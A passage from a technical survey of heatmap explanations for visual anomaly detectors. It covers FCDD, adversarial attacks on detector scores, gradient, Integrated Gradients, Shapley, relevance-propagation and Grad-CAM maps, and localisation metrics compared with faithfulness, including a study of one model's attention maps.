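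An explanation is therefore not safe from manipulation just because it is part of the model. If anything protects FCDD, it is the small receptive field. A pattern in the corner could change only the map entries near the corner, so a forger who used it to trigger a false alarm would turn that corner of the map red. The pattern could not hide a scratch in the middle of the part.

Another kind of attack changes the image instead of the detector. In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) changed each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, too little for a person to notice, to raise the anomaly scores of intact pixels and lower those of defective ones. PatchCore's pixel AUROC on MVTec AD fell from 98.1% to 4.2%, so intact pixels nearly always scored higher than defective ones. Averaged over eight datasets, none of the ten established detectors stayed above 14% under attack,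 while PatchGuard, a transformer trained on such altered images, scored 81.1%. Khan and Krawczyk found the same kind of reversal in the scores of a DINOv2 detector, and recovered much of the loss by scoring several slightly shifted copies of the image and training a small network to clean up the features.

Nafez and colleagues did not include FCDD in their comparison, and their attack raises a different issue from the one in the conjecture. The manipulation described by Anders and colleagues falsifies the explanation while preserving the model's output, whereas this attack changes the detector's output, and a map that turns red on intact metal may show quite accurately what the detector is responding to. But Nafez and colleagues also argue, from a simplified model of a single transformer layer, that a token is easier to attack when it draws on fewer other tokens, and they suggest that convolutional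 networks with small receptive fields may be similar. If they are right, the small receptive fields that make FCDD's map easy to interpret also make its output easier to attack.

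## Gradients, Grad-CAM and relevance propagation applied to an anomaly score

FCDD outputs its own map, but many detectors output only an anomaly score. To get a heatmap from one of these, an engineer has to divide the score among the pixels using an attribution method. Researchers designed most attribution methods for classifiers, and one problem with applying them to an anomaly score is that several maps can add up exactly to the same score and still mark different pixels.

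### From a class score to an anomaly score

A classifier that labels a photograph "cat" also computes a score for "dog", so a heatmap can show which pixels favoured cat over dog. An anomaly detector computes one score and has no list of the ways in which an image can be abnormal. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, illustrate the difference with aeroplanes. A network can recognise an aeroplane by storing many templates and answering yes if any of them matches. To recognise photographs without an aeroplane in the same way, it would need a template for every picture that lacks one. It is far easier to call an image an outlier if all the aeroplane templates fail to match. With $u_j$ for the stored examples and $k$ for a similarity that shrinks with distance, the two scores are

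$$i(x) = \max_j\, k(\|x-u_j\|) \qquad o(x) = \min_j\, \|x-u_j\|$$

They conclude that normal and anomalous verdicts need different explanations. The best explanation of a normal verdict is the training example that the image resembles. If the image coincides with that example, the score decreases equally in every direction, so no pixel stands out. The stored examples explain little about an outlier, because it is about equally far from all of them. The useful information is the direction in which the outlier differs from them, which a heatmap can show.

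An anomaly can also be a missing part. If a transistor is absent from a circuit board, the pixels responsible for the high score show ordinary bare board, so a method that highlights strong visual features will not mark them. Blanking out a suspicious area may even raise the score.

Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon want an anomaly score that is never negative and keeps growing as the image moves away from the data. A probability density shrinks with distance. If it falls as $e^{-d^2}$ with distance $d$, it is 0.0001 at a distance of 3 and practically zero at 6, so there is almost nothing left to divide among the pixels of a very abnormal image. Its negative logarithm grows from 9 at a distance of 3 to 36 at 6.

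### The plain gradient

The gradient measures how fast the score $s$ changes when one pixel changes slightly:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}$$

Most gradient heatmaps show the absolute value or square of the gradient. For the three-pixel autoencoder, which replaces each pixel with the mean $m$ of the three, the gradient is $2(x_i - m)$. The damaged image (1,1,4) has a mean of 2 and a score of 6, so its gradient is (−2,−2,4). Brightening the damaged pixel raises the score, while brightening an intact one lowers it because the three values move closer together.

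This describes the detector correctly, but it does not divide up the score. The three entries add up to 0, and half of the map's total absolute value lies on intact pixels. Kauffmann and colleagues make the same objection in general terms: a gradient explains how the score varies, not how large it is. If the score is the plain distance to a stored image, the gradient has length 1 however far away that image is, so a scratched part and a wrecked one get equally strong maps. The gradient can also be zero where the score peaks. Suppose normal parts have a brightness of either 0 or 10. A part with a brightness of 5 is as abnormal as a part between the two groups can be, but its score is at a local maximum, so the gradient is zero and the map is blank.

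In deep networks the gradient also fluctuates sharply between neighbouring pixels, which makes the map noisy. In 2018 work on brain scans by Zimmerer and colleagues, the convolutional layers produced checkerboard patterns. They computed the gradient by guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it goes back through the network, and blurred the result with a Gaussian. These maps are easier to read, but they no longer show the gradient of the score.

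### Integrated Gradients and the choice of a normal image

Integrated Gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, does divide up the score. It starts from a baseline image $x'$, moves in a straight line to the image $x$, and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)\,dt$$

The entries add up to $s(x) - s(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations.

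The usual baseline for classifiers is a black image. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, note that a pixel that is black in the photograph matches this baseline, so it gets zero attribution even if the model relied on it, for example to recognise a blackbird. A hole in a bright metal sheet also photographs as black, so with this baseline it would get no attribution however much it raised the anomaly score.

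Anomaly detection adds a second difficulty, because a black image is roughly neutral to a classifier but grossly anomalous to a detector trained on photographs of bottles. If a chipped bottle scores 6 and the black baseline scores 40, the heatmap's entries have to add up to −34, so the heatmap explains why the chipped bottle scores lower than the black image.

A normal image is the obvious alternative, but there are many normal images. In the three-pixel model every image $(c,c,c)$ has a score of zero, so from any such baseline the entries add up to the full score. The integral works out at

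$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - c)(x_i - m)$$

For (1,1,4), this gives a different map for each baseline:

| Baseline | Map | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0), black | (−1,−1,8) | 6 |
| (1,1,1), normal | (0,0,6) | 6 |
| (2,2,2), normal | (1,1,4) | 6 |
| (3,3,3), normal | (2,2,2) | 6 |

The map from (2,2,2) is the residual map, because (2,2,2) is the model's own reconstruction. The map from (1,1,1) assigns the whole score to the damaged pixel. The map from (3,3,3) gives all three pixels equal shares, because compared with (3,3,3) two of them are far too dark and the third is only slightly too bright. The black image is not normal, since normal brightness runs from 1 to 3, but this model copies it perfectly and so also gives it a score of zero.

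All four maps are correct about the detector. Each one explains why the damaged image scored higher than a particular baseline image, so checking that a map adds up to the score can't tell us which one to use. If we know that the part looked like (1,1,1) before the damage, an inspector wants the map from that baseline, but the detector doesn't have that information. The normal image nearest to (1,1,4) is (2,2,2), and the map from that baseline spreads a third of the score over intact pixels.

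As one remedy, Lundstrom and colleagues describe using training images as baselines and averaging the maps. In the three-pixel model, the average depends only on the mean brightness of those images. If their brightness values are spread evenly between 1 and 3, the result is again (1,1,4). If most are near 1, it is close to (0,0,6). The choice of training images can therefore change the explanation even when the detector and the damaged part stay the same. Other remedies average over a black and a white baseline, or start from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpen it. To reduce noise in the map, some versions add random noise to several copies of the image and average their maps, while others take a less direct path that avoids regions where the gradient is erratic.

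Integrated Gradients was appealing partly because it was claimed to be unique. Sundararajan and colleagues listed properties that any attribution should have, such as completeness and giving zero to a pixel that the model ignores. They argued that only methods that add up gradients along a path have these properties, and that only the straight path always treats interchangeable pixels alike. Lundstrom and colleagues found a gap in the argument. The argument relies on a theorem about sharing costs among customers, where more demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. A neural network's output can fall when an input rises, so the theorem does not apply directly. Lundstrom and colleagues give a counterexample and repair the claim by adding a condition. Even the repaired claim would not single out one of the four maps that the method produced in the table above, because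 the baseline is an input to the method.

No baseline helps with the image (9,9,9), which the autoencoder copies perfectly. The image's mean is 9, so every entry of the formula is zero. An attribution can only divide up the score that the detector computed, and here the detector missed the anomaly.

### Shapley values of the reconstruction error

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Each member gets the average difference that they make when they join, taken over every order in which the team could assemble. For $n$ pixels, let $v(S)$ be the score when the pixels in the set $S$ have their actual values and the others have baseline values. Then

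$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The values add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. The score in the three-pixel model is quadratic, and Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree for quadratic functions, so the table above would stay the same.

The number of sets doubles with every pixel. Three pixels have eight sets, but a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has far too many to evaluate, so programs estimate the Shapley values from samples. Kernel SHAP, a popular estimator, uses only the model's inputs and outputs and takes its baseline values from a small background set of examples.

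*Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (Antwarg, Miller and colleagues, 2019) applies Kernel SHAP separately to each of the inputs with the largest reconstruction errors, to compute how much every other input moved its reconstruction. Inputs that pushed the reconstruction away from the true value contributed to the anomaly, and those that pushed it towards the true value offset it.

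In the three-pixel model, the Shapley values trace an error on an intact pixel to the damaged one, which the residual map does not do. The intact first pixel is 1, but the autoencoder redraws it as 2. With (1,1,1) as the background, the damaged third pixel accounts for the whole shift from 1 to 2 and the second pixel for none of it. With (2,2,2) as the background, the values change to +2/3 for the third pixel and −1/3 for the second. The details depend on the background here too, but the Shapley values still attribute the error to the third pixel.

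Antwarg and colleagues developed the method for tables of data. Their worked example is a prescription with ten entries that gives a large amount of painkillers to a healthy 30-year-old who was recently in a car accident. They also tested the method on autoencoders in which they had built the links between inputs themselves, and it identified the right inputs. A photograph would need a separate run for each badly redrawn pixel, with thousands of inputs in every run, so the method would be practical only if the pixels were grouped into patches.

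### Relevance propagation for distances

Relevance propagation starts at the score and works backwards through the model, dividing the share of the score that reaches each layer among that layer's inputs. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon worked out the rules for one-class support vector machines, which compare an image with a small set of stored training examples. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann and colleagues extended the rules to density models, autoencoders and deep one-class networks. All of these models compute distances, and some then take a soft minimum.

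Let $h_j = \|x-u_j\|^2$ be the squared distance from the image to stored example $j$. The score of a density model is, up to a constant,

$$s = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\sum_j e^{-\gamma h_j}$$

This is close to the smallest $h_j$ when $\gamma$ is large. The backward pass first divides the score among the stored examples, with the largest share going to the nearest:

$$R_j = \frac{e^{-\gamma h_j}}{\sum_k e^{-\gamma h_k}}\; s$$

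Each example's share then goes to the pixels in proportion to their squared differences from that example, and each pixel adds up what it receives:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(x_i - u_{ij})^2}{h_j}\; R_j$$

Take a density model that has stored (1,1,1), (2,2,2) and (3,3,3), with $\gamma = 1$. For the damaged image (1,1,4) the score is 5.91, and the rules share it out as follows (rounded):

| Stored example | Squared distance | Share of the score | Passed to the pixels |
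|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 9 | 0.27 | (0, 0, 0.27) |
| (2,2,2) | 6 | 5.37 | (0.90, 0.90, 3.58) |
| (3,3,3) | 9 | 0.27 | (0.12, 0.12, 0.03) |
| All three | | 5.91 | (1.01, 1.01, 3.88) |

With a larger $\gamma$, all the relevance goes to the nearest example and the map becomes (1,1,4). In the 2018 paper, Kauffmann and colleagues derived the division among pixels by running Integrated Gradients from each stored example. The method therefore uses the nearest normal examples as its baseline. This is a sensible choice, but these examples don't always show what the part would look like without its damage.

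For an autoencoder, the rule treats the reconstruction as a fixed image and divides the score among the pixels in proportion to their squared differences from it. This does not account for the damaged pixel's effect on the reconstruction, so the result is the residual map, with the same third of the score wrongly assigned to intact pixels.

In a deep one-class network the score is the squared length of the feature vector $\phi(x)$, so each feature starts with a share of $\phi_k^2$. To carry the shares down to the pixels, Kauffmann and colleagues use standard rules for neural networks. If unit $k$ receives the values $a_j$ with the weights $w_{jk}$, then

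$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \rho\, w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_l a_l\,(w_{lk} + \rho\, w_{lk}^+)}\; R_k$$

where $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $\rho$ is a constant that the user chooses. Suppose a unit receives 2 with a weight of 1, and 1 with a weight of −1, and has a relevance of 1 to pass on. With $\rho = 0$ the two inputs get 2 and −1, and with $\rho = 1$ they get 1.33 and −0.33. Both pairs add up to 1. Larger values favour the inputs that pushed the unit up, which makes the maps steadier, so the choice of $\rho$ changes the heatmap without changing its total.

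The backward pass is fast because it goes through the model only once, and it needs no training images beyond those stored in the model. In 2018, Kauffmann and colleagues tried it on models trained on 7 × 7 patches of a single picture. Such models should pick out whatever is unusual within that picture. They added a circular distortion, too faint for a person to see, to a photograph of a grid. The map marked the distorted edges, which an ordinary edge filter did not single out, so it contained information beyond the picture's edges. They also found that the maps reacted to artefacts from resizing a picture.

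In another test, each normal image had a handwritten digit in the left panel and nothing in the right. The outliers had an extra digit on the right, and some also had the wrong digit on the left. Relevance propagation marked both faults. Kauffmann and colleagues compared it with a Gaussian model that had a separate variance for every pixel. The map for that model largely ignored the wrong digit on the left, where normal images vary a great deal. They count this as an incorrect explanation because, in their view, an outlier score should not shrink distances in some directions. But the Gaussian's score did depend mostly on the right panel, so the map accurately explained a score they considered poor. PaDiM deliberately uses the kind of weighting they object to, so that a deviation counts for less where normal images vary more.

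### Grad-CAM on the anomaly score

Grad-CAM looks at a late convolutional layer instead of the pixels. The layer outputs a grid for each of its channels, and each channel responds to some visual pattern. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ the number of cells in the grid. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over the grid to get one weight for each channel, adds up the weighted channels, and replaces negative results with zero:

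$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

When Grad-CAM is applied to a classifier, $s$ is the score of one class. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the anomaly score instead, and also runs the calculation with $-s$ to mark regions that lower the score. Suppose a layer has two channels on a row of three cells, with values of (0,0,3) and (2,2,2) and weights of 1 and −0.5. The weighted sum is (−1,−1,2), and setting its negative values to zero gives (0,0,2) as the map for $s$. For $-s$ the signs are reversed before this step, so the map is (1,1,0). A detector has no rival class, but the two maps show an inspector which regions raise the anomaly score and which lower it.

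Yang and colleagues trained their detector to treat the digit 0 as normal and showed both kinds of map on handwritten digits. The lowest-scoring images were closed, regular zeros, and the highest-scoring were often long strokes like a 1. They take this as a sign that the model judges by the digit's shape. But the test has nothing independent to check the maps against, and a 0 and a 1 differ nearly everywhere, so almost any map of the strokes would look reasonable.

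Grad-CAM maps are coarse. A typical network for images of 224 × 224 pixels ends in a grid of 7 × 7 cells, so a scratch four pixels wide becomes a patch at least 32 pixels wide. Grad-CAM also tends to produce a blob in the middle of the picture, because most products sit there and the channels respond more to the product than to the plain background. Defects are on the product too, so the blob overlaps many defect masks by chance. Missing parts are even harder to highlight, because Grad-CAM multiplies its weights by the channels' values. If the channels respond weakly to the bare circuit board where a part should be, no weight can make it stand out.

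Self-supervised detectors often need an attribution method such as Grad-CAM, because they learn from an artificial task and don't produce a heatmap themselves. CutPaste trains a network to tell intact images from copies in which a patch has been moved, then computes the anomaly score with a simple density model on the network's output. It uses Grad-CAM to show what drove the whole-image detector's decisions. Its sharp heatmaps come from a second detector, trained on small patches for accurate localisation. The second detector solves the problem of coarseness, but an engineer who shows its heatmap next to the whole-image detector's verdict is explaining one network with the output of another.

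A smoother route from score to pixels is possible when the density model is differentiable. Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-Class Classification*, fit a kernel density estimate to self-supervised features $f(x)$ and carry its gradient through the network with the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KDE}(f(x))}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KDE}(f(x))}{\partial f(x)}\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

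This method works with any differentiable features and explains the density the detector uses, rather than the artificial training task. It is still a plain gradient, with the weaknesses described above. Sohn and colleagues say the resulting pictures confirm that the classifier's decisions are intuitive to humans, which is a judgement of plausibility.

### Gradients from variational autoencoders

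The penalty for unusual codes in a variational autoencoder has no map of its own. For a code number with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma^2\right)$$

Zimmerer, Isensee and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Localization using Variational Auto-Encoders*, compared five heatmaps from the same model: the reconstruction error, the gradient of that error, the gradient of the penalty, the gradient of both together, and the product of the reconstruction error and the penalty's gradient. They trained on scans of 1,000 healthy people and tested on scans of 250 tumour patients, varying the length of the code, the image size and the assumed noise. The penalty's gradient and the product did best in most settings.

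They argue that the penalty's gradient is less sensitive to choices such as the code length, which other researchers set for their reconstruction maps by testing on labelled tumours. An unsupervised method should not need such labels. With default settings the method reached a Dice score of 0.36 on the tumours. With settings tuned on labelled scans it reached 0.44, compared with 0.42 for another group's variational autoencoder that used the reconstruction error alone. Two older methods designed by hand for brain tumours reached 0.72 and 0.75.

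These gradients also have a theoretical justification. The penalty and the reconstruction error together approximate the image's negative log-probability, so their gradient points in the direction in which the image becomes less probable fastest. Statisticians call the gradient of the log-probability the score, which is different from an anomaly score. *A Case for the Score* (2019) used this gradient to mark brain tumours and slightly improved on the best earlier AUROC of 0.92.

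Multiplying the reconstruction error by the penalty's gradient can hide an anomaly that only one of them detects. Suppose the three-pixel model becomes a variational autoencoder whose code has a fixed variance and the mean $\mu = m - 2$, so that the middle of the normal range gets a code of 0. The penalty's gradient is then $(m-2)/3$ at every pixel. For (9,9,9) it is 2.33 at each pixel, which correctly marks the whole image, but the reconstruction error is zero. For (1,1,4), $m$ is 2, so the gradient is zero and only the reconstruction error reveals the damage. The product is blank in both cases. Real codes have hundreds of numbers and seldom cancel this exactly, but the problem can still occur.

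Results on other images were less favourable. Zhou, Deng and Wu (2020), in *Unsupervised anomaly localization using VAE and beta-VAE*, found that the robustness of the penalty's gradient depends entirely on the settings of the model and on the dataset. *Iterative energy-based projection on a normal data manifold for anomaly localization* (2020) compared the maps on MVTec AD, all computed from one variational autoencoder. These are the pixel AUROCs for four textures:

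| Texture | Reconstruction error | Penalty's gradient | Product | Iterative projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 0.537 | 0.553 | 0.555 | 0.735 |
| Grid | 0.823 | 0.507 | 0.790 | 0.961 |
| Leather | 0.783 | 0.627 | 0.791 | 0.925 |
| Tile | 0.547 | 0.623 | 0.588 | 0.654 |

On grid, the penalty's gradient was no better than chance, and the product was worse than the plain error. The last column shows the paper's own method, which follows the gradient for many small steps, changing the image until the model scores it as normal, and then compares the result with the original. Its map is the difference between these two images, so it depends less on the gradient at a single point.

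*Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) applies the Grad-CAM formula to the encoder, using the sum of the means of all the code numbers in place of the score. A model trained on the digit 1 highlighted the top bar of a 7. On surveillance video of a footpath, where the anomalies were cars, bicycles and wheelchairs, the maps reached pixel AUROCs of 0.89, 0.92 and 0.91 with layers of 50 × 50, 25 × 25 and 12 × 12 cells, compared with 0.86 for the reconstruction error. The 25 × 25 layer did better than the 50 × 50 layer, so moving to an earlier layer only partly fixes coarse maps.

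But the sum of the means is not an anomaly score. Its gradient weights every code number equally, whether its mean is the usual 0 or a very unusual 5. The gradient of the penalty would weight each one by $\mu$, so unusual numbers would count for more. Liu and colleagues also describe a variant that compares the image's code with the codes of normal images, which comes closer to measuring abnormality.

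*Constrained unsupervised anomaly segmentation* (2022) reports that Grad-CAM maps from a variational autoencoder had a correlation of 0.98 with maps made by summing the channels without gradient weights. The gradient mainly rescaled the values. If this holds more widely, these heatmaps mostly show where the encoder's features are strong, and they would look much the same whichever output was being explained.

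### A 2026 detector with three gradient maps

Despite these problems, new detectors still use gradients for their maps. *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (Das and Bhuyan, 2026) deals with training sets in which some of the supposedly normal images are defective. The detector's anomaly score is a weighted geometric mean of three numbers: how far the image deviates from normal (weight 0.55), how uncertain a classifier is about it (0.10), and how strongly a segmentation branch marks its most suspicious pixels (0.35).

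For the heatmap they compute the gradient of each number with respect to the pixels and to a late layer, take absolute values, normalise each of the three maps, average them with equal weight, and smooth the result. This makes the map less noisy, but it no longer matches the score. If $\hat s_c$ are the three numbers after rescaling and $w_c$ their weights, the gradient of the combined score is

$$\nabla s = s\sum_c w_c\,\frac{\nabla \hat s_c}{\hat s_c}$$

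In this formula the uncertainty gradient has a weight of 0.10, but it makes up a third of the heatmap. It is also the weakest of the three cues, with an image AUROC of 0.622 on MVTec AD when used alone. The uncertainty is highest when the classifier puts the chance of a defect at 50% and close to zero when the classifier is sure there is a defect. Taking absolute values gives the same colour to pixels that make the image more suspicious and pixels that make the classifier more certain. Das and Bhuyan describe their maps as closely aligned with the model's decision process. The maps do use the detector's three cues, but they combine them differently than the detector does.

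With 10% of the training images contaminated and ten labelled defects per category, the detector had the highest image AUROCs of the seven methods compared, at 0.957 on MVTec AD and 0.908 on VisA, a collection of photographs of 12 kinds of product. Its maps had a pixel AUROC of 0.929 on MVTec AD, close to the best score of 0.934. On VisA they reached 0.858, while PaDiM had the best maps at 0.960, although its image AUROC there was only 0.711.

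## Finding the defect and explaining the detector are different achievements

Papers on anomaly detection usually support their heatmaps with a pixel AUROC, such as the 0.960 that PaDiM's maps reached on VisA. This score doesn't depend on the detector's verdict, so a map can score very well without explaining that verdict.

### Comparing a map with a mask

Researchers mostly use four measures of localisation accuracy. One is pixel AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen defective pixel scores above a randomly chosen intact one, with ties counting as half.

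Average precision puts more weight on false alarms. At any threshold, recall is the share of defective pixels that the map marks, and precision is the share of marked pixels that are defective. Lowering the threshold step by step raises the recall from $R_{n-1}$ to $R_n$, and average precision weights the precision $P_n$ at each step by that gain:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

Per-region overlap, or PRO, counts every defect equally, whatever its size. If $M$ is the set of marked pixels and $C_1,\dots,C_K$ are the separate defective regions,

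$$\mathrm{PRO} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|M\cap C_k|}{|C_k|}$$

A map that covers all of a 900-pixel stain and none of a 100-pixel scratch covers 90% of the defective pixels, but its PRO is only 50%. Most papers average PRO over the thresholds at which the map marks up to 30% of the intact pixels.

Intersection over union, or IoU, divides the number of pixels in both the marked area and the mask by the number in at least one of them. It depends on the threshold, so benchmarks often report the best value over all thresholds. IoU equals $D/(2-D)$, where $D$ is the Dice coefficient, so a Dice of 0.5 is an IoU of 0.33.

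These measures can disagree widely about the same map. Suppose a photograph of 100 × 100 pixels shows a defect of 10 × 10 pixels, and the map is a uniform red square of 20 × 20 pixels around it, with blue everywhere else. The red area is four times too large. Now crop the photograph and the map to the 30 × 30 pixels around the defect:

| Measure | Whole photograph | Cropped photograph |
|---|---|---|
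| Pixel AUROC | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| PRO, up to 30% of intact pixels | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Average precision | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Best IoU | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The red square is the same in both cases. Pixel AUROC and PRO are high for the whole photograph because they measure false alarms as a share of the intact surface, which is large.

The same thing happens on MVTec AD, where defects cover only 2.7% of the test pixels. If a map marked every defective pixel and 5% of the intact ones, its pixel AUROC would be at least 0.95, but only 36% of the marked pixels would be defective. In a 2025 benchmark, PatchCore's maps reached a pixel AUROC of 98.3% and a PRO score of 94.2% on this dataset, but an average precision of 59.9% and a best IoU of 44.9%. If the marked area covered the whole defect, an IoU of 44.9% would mean it was more than twice the defect's size. PatchCore computes its maps on a coarse grid and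 then blurs them, which is consistent with marking too large an area. In the same benchmark, DeSTSeg, which trains a segmentation network on artificial defects, had a lower pixel AUROC (92.0%) but a higher average precision (71.1%) and best IoU (52.8%). Which detector has the better maps therefore depends on whether an operator minds a marked area that is too large.

A heatmap can reach a pixel AUROC well above 0.5 without a detector. In *Deciding Without Pointing* (November 2026), Hsiang-Hung Lee drew the same blob in the middle of every frame and computed the pixel AUROC separately for each defective image. The average was 0.760 on MVTec AD and 0.824 on VisA, because photographers put the product in the middle.

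### Localisation against faithfulness

A map can mark the defect or miss it, and it can show what the score depends on or fail to. All four combinations are possible. For the factory whose detector relies on the date stamp, they look like this:

| | Shows what the score depends on | Does not show it |
|---|---|---|
| Marks the defect | The engineers retrain the detector on stamps from every month. It now relies on the scratch, and its own map is red there. | The engineers show a scratch-segmentation network's map beside the old detector's verdict. |
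| Misses the defect | The old detector's own map is red on the stamp. | Someone exports the old detector's map with its axes swapped, and it is red on bare metal. |

The segmentation network has learned from outlines of scratches, so its map could score almost perfectly on all four measures. It would score just as well if the engineers replaced the detector with a coin toss. The old detector's map gets an IoU of zero, so anyone who chose between the two maps by their benchmark scores would discard the detector's map. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee found the same error, swapped axes, in the maps of a brain-scan model.

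Agreement with masks is still some evidence about the detector if the score is computed directly from the values in the map. If an FCDD with small receptive fields produces maps that match the masks closely, its score must come largely from the defects. The evidence is weaker when the map is less closely tied to the score, and a map from a separate network provides none.

### A model that detects defects without pointing at them

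*Deciding Without Pointing* measures both properties in one released model, Cloudflare's Clef-flash. This decision model answers a set question about an image by giving a probability for each possible answer, and it writes no text. A large network, the backbone, processes the image and the question, and a small network on top, the head, computes the probabilities. Lee asked the model whether products had a visible defect, without showing it any normal examples. The model reached an image AUROC of 0.924 on MVTec AD but only 0.668 on the harder MVTec AD 2.

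The head uses attention, which means that it gives a weight to every part of its input, including the 16 × 16 cells into which the model divides the image. Software can display these weights as a heatmap, and people often read such heatmaps as a record of where a model looked. Lee compared this map with several others:

- The backbone has attention weights of its own, running from the words of the question to the image.
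- The model can answer a separate yes-or-no question about each cell of a 3 × 3 grid.
- A probe compares the backbone's internal features with those of 60 normal images, much as PatchCore does.
- Lee also retrained the head on artificial defects with known outlines, so that its attention would fall on them.

To find out what the decision depended on, Lee divided each image into 64 blocks, replaced one block at a time with the matching block of a normal photograph, and recorded how far the model's preference for "defective" dropped. A rank correlation then compares the order of the blocks on a map with their order by size of drop. It is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. These are the results on the MVTec AD test images:

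| Map | Pixel AUROC per image | Rank correlation with the drops |
|---|---|---|
| Head's attention, as released | 0.391 | −0.016 |
| Nine yes-or-no questions | 0.816 | not reported |
| Backbone's attention | 0.862 | 0.030 |
| Head's attention after retraining | 0.896 | 0.002 |
| Probe with 60 normal images | 0.933 | −0.029 (intact blocks only) |
| PatchCore with 16 normal images | 0.979 | not applicable |

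The map from the released head locates defects worse than chance, and worse than a map taken from a different photograph of the same product, which scored 0.561 on the full test set. It also does not show what the decision depends on. When Lee hid the whole image from the head's attention, the image AUROC and every verdict stayed the same. Information about the image instead reaches the decision through a few summary vectors that the backbone fills while it processes the request.

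The decision does depend on the defect. Replacing all the defective blocks reversed the verdict on 76.2% of the images that the model had flagged, while replacing as many intact blocks reversed 3.4%. Replacing a single defective block lowered the preference more, on average, than replacing a single intact one, but the reverse was true for cable and grid. Used as a map, these drops in preference had a pixel AUROC of 0.630, lower than that of the blob in the middle of the frame. The map that comes closest to showing what the decision depends on therefore localises defects poorly, and the maps that localise them well hardly match it.

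The retrained head is the clearest case. Lee trained it on VisA to match the masks of artificial defects pasted into normal images, and it located the real defects in MVTec AD well without having been trained on that dataset. But the correlation between its map and the drops in its own decision was 0.002. Retraining also lowered the image AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04 in three runs, though Lee considers this loss inconclusive.

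The backbone's attention map marks defects largely because the request is about defects. On the same photographs, replacing the question about defects with "Does this image show a bottle?" (or whichever product it was) lowered the map's pixel AUROC from 0.862 to 0.708. Asking whether the image was in colour lowered it to 0.613, and also removing the description of the inspection task brought it below chance.

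The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they look. A scratch may lie in two or three of the 64 blocks, and the order of the rest is probably mostly noise, which pulls any map's correlation towards zero. The 76.2% result also means that on most flagged images, a map that marks the defect does mark something the decision depends on. The correlations do count against reading a redder block as more important than a paler one. The maps alone could not show that the decision depended on the defect. Lee had to replace blocks to find out, which takes about 40 seconds per image, compared with 0.6 seconds for the verdict.

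These results come from one family of models, and the backbone may have been trained on images from MVTec AD. A larger version, Clef, did no better. The attention map from its head reached a pixel AUROC of 0.549 on MVTec AD, about the same as a map made from a different photograph.

These results favor PatchCore for an engineer who wants a good heatmap next to Clef-flash's verdict, because it had the best pixel AUROC and takes a hundredth of a second. But PatchCore's map would show nothing about how Clef-flash reached its decision, just as the scratch-segmentation map shows nothing about the date-stamp detector.

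### When "faithful" means "correct"

*Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (September 2026) claims that its explanations are largely faithful because they agree with the true type of anomaly 73.8% of the time, ranging from 81.5% for breakfast boxes to 52.9% for pushpins. A simple calculation shows why this rate does not measure faithfulness.

The detector has five branches. Three detect wrong numbers or combinations of parts, which the paper calls logical anomalies, and two detect damaged patches, which it calls structural anomalies. The detector divides each branch's score by the 99th percentile of that score on normal images, so 1 is the edge of the normal range. The anomaly score is the sixth root of the sum of the sixth powers of the five results. To explain the anomaly, the detector labels it logical or structural according to which group of branches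 exceeds 1 by more.

Suppose the three logical branches are at 1.3 each and the two structural ones at 1.8 and 1.0. If the detector adds up the excesses over 1, the logical group has the larger total, 0.9 to 0.8, and the explanation is "logical". But the anomaly score is based on a sum of sixth powers. The sixth power of 1.3 is 4.8 and that of 1.8 is 34.0, so a single structural branch supplies 69% of the sum. If a component is missing from the part, the explanation "logical" counts among the correct 73.8%, although it misdescribes how the detector reached its result. The explanation "structural" would describe the detector better but count as an error.

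In *AnomalyJev*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explicitly define faithfulness as the correctness of an explanation's claims. They extract each written explanation's claims about the verdict, defect type and defect location, and compare them with the annotations. An explanation with the correct verdict starts with a score of 1. The first wrong claim lowers the score by 0.5, and further wrong claims lower it by up to another 0.25.

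Suppose that, in the factory, a written explanation attributes the alarm on a scratched part to a misprint at the top, where the date stamp is. The verdict is correct but the type and location are wrong, so the explanation scores 0.25. An explanation that names the scratch and its correct location scores 1. As an account of the detector, however, the first explanation is close to the truth and the second is false. The scores don't reflect this because the evaluation uses only the explanation's text and the annotations. Correct descriptions are useful, and the method agrees closely with the ratings of human experts, who also judged correctness. But a reader who knows the term from Jacovi and Goldberg will mistake a high score for evidence about the model.

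### Factory workers and radiologists with heatmaps

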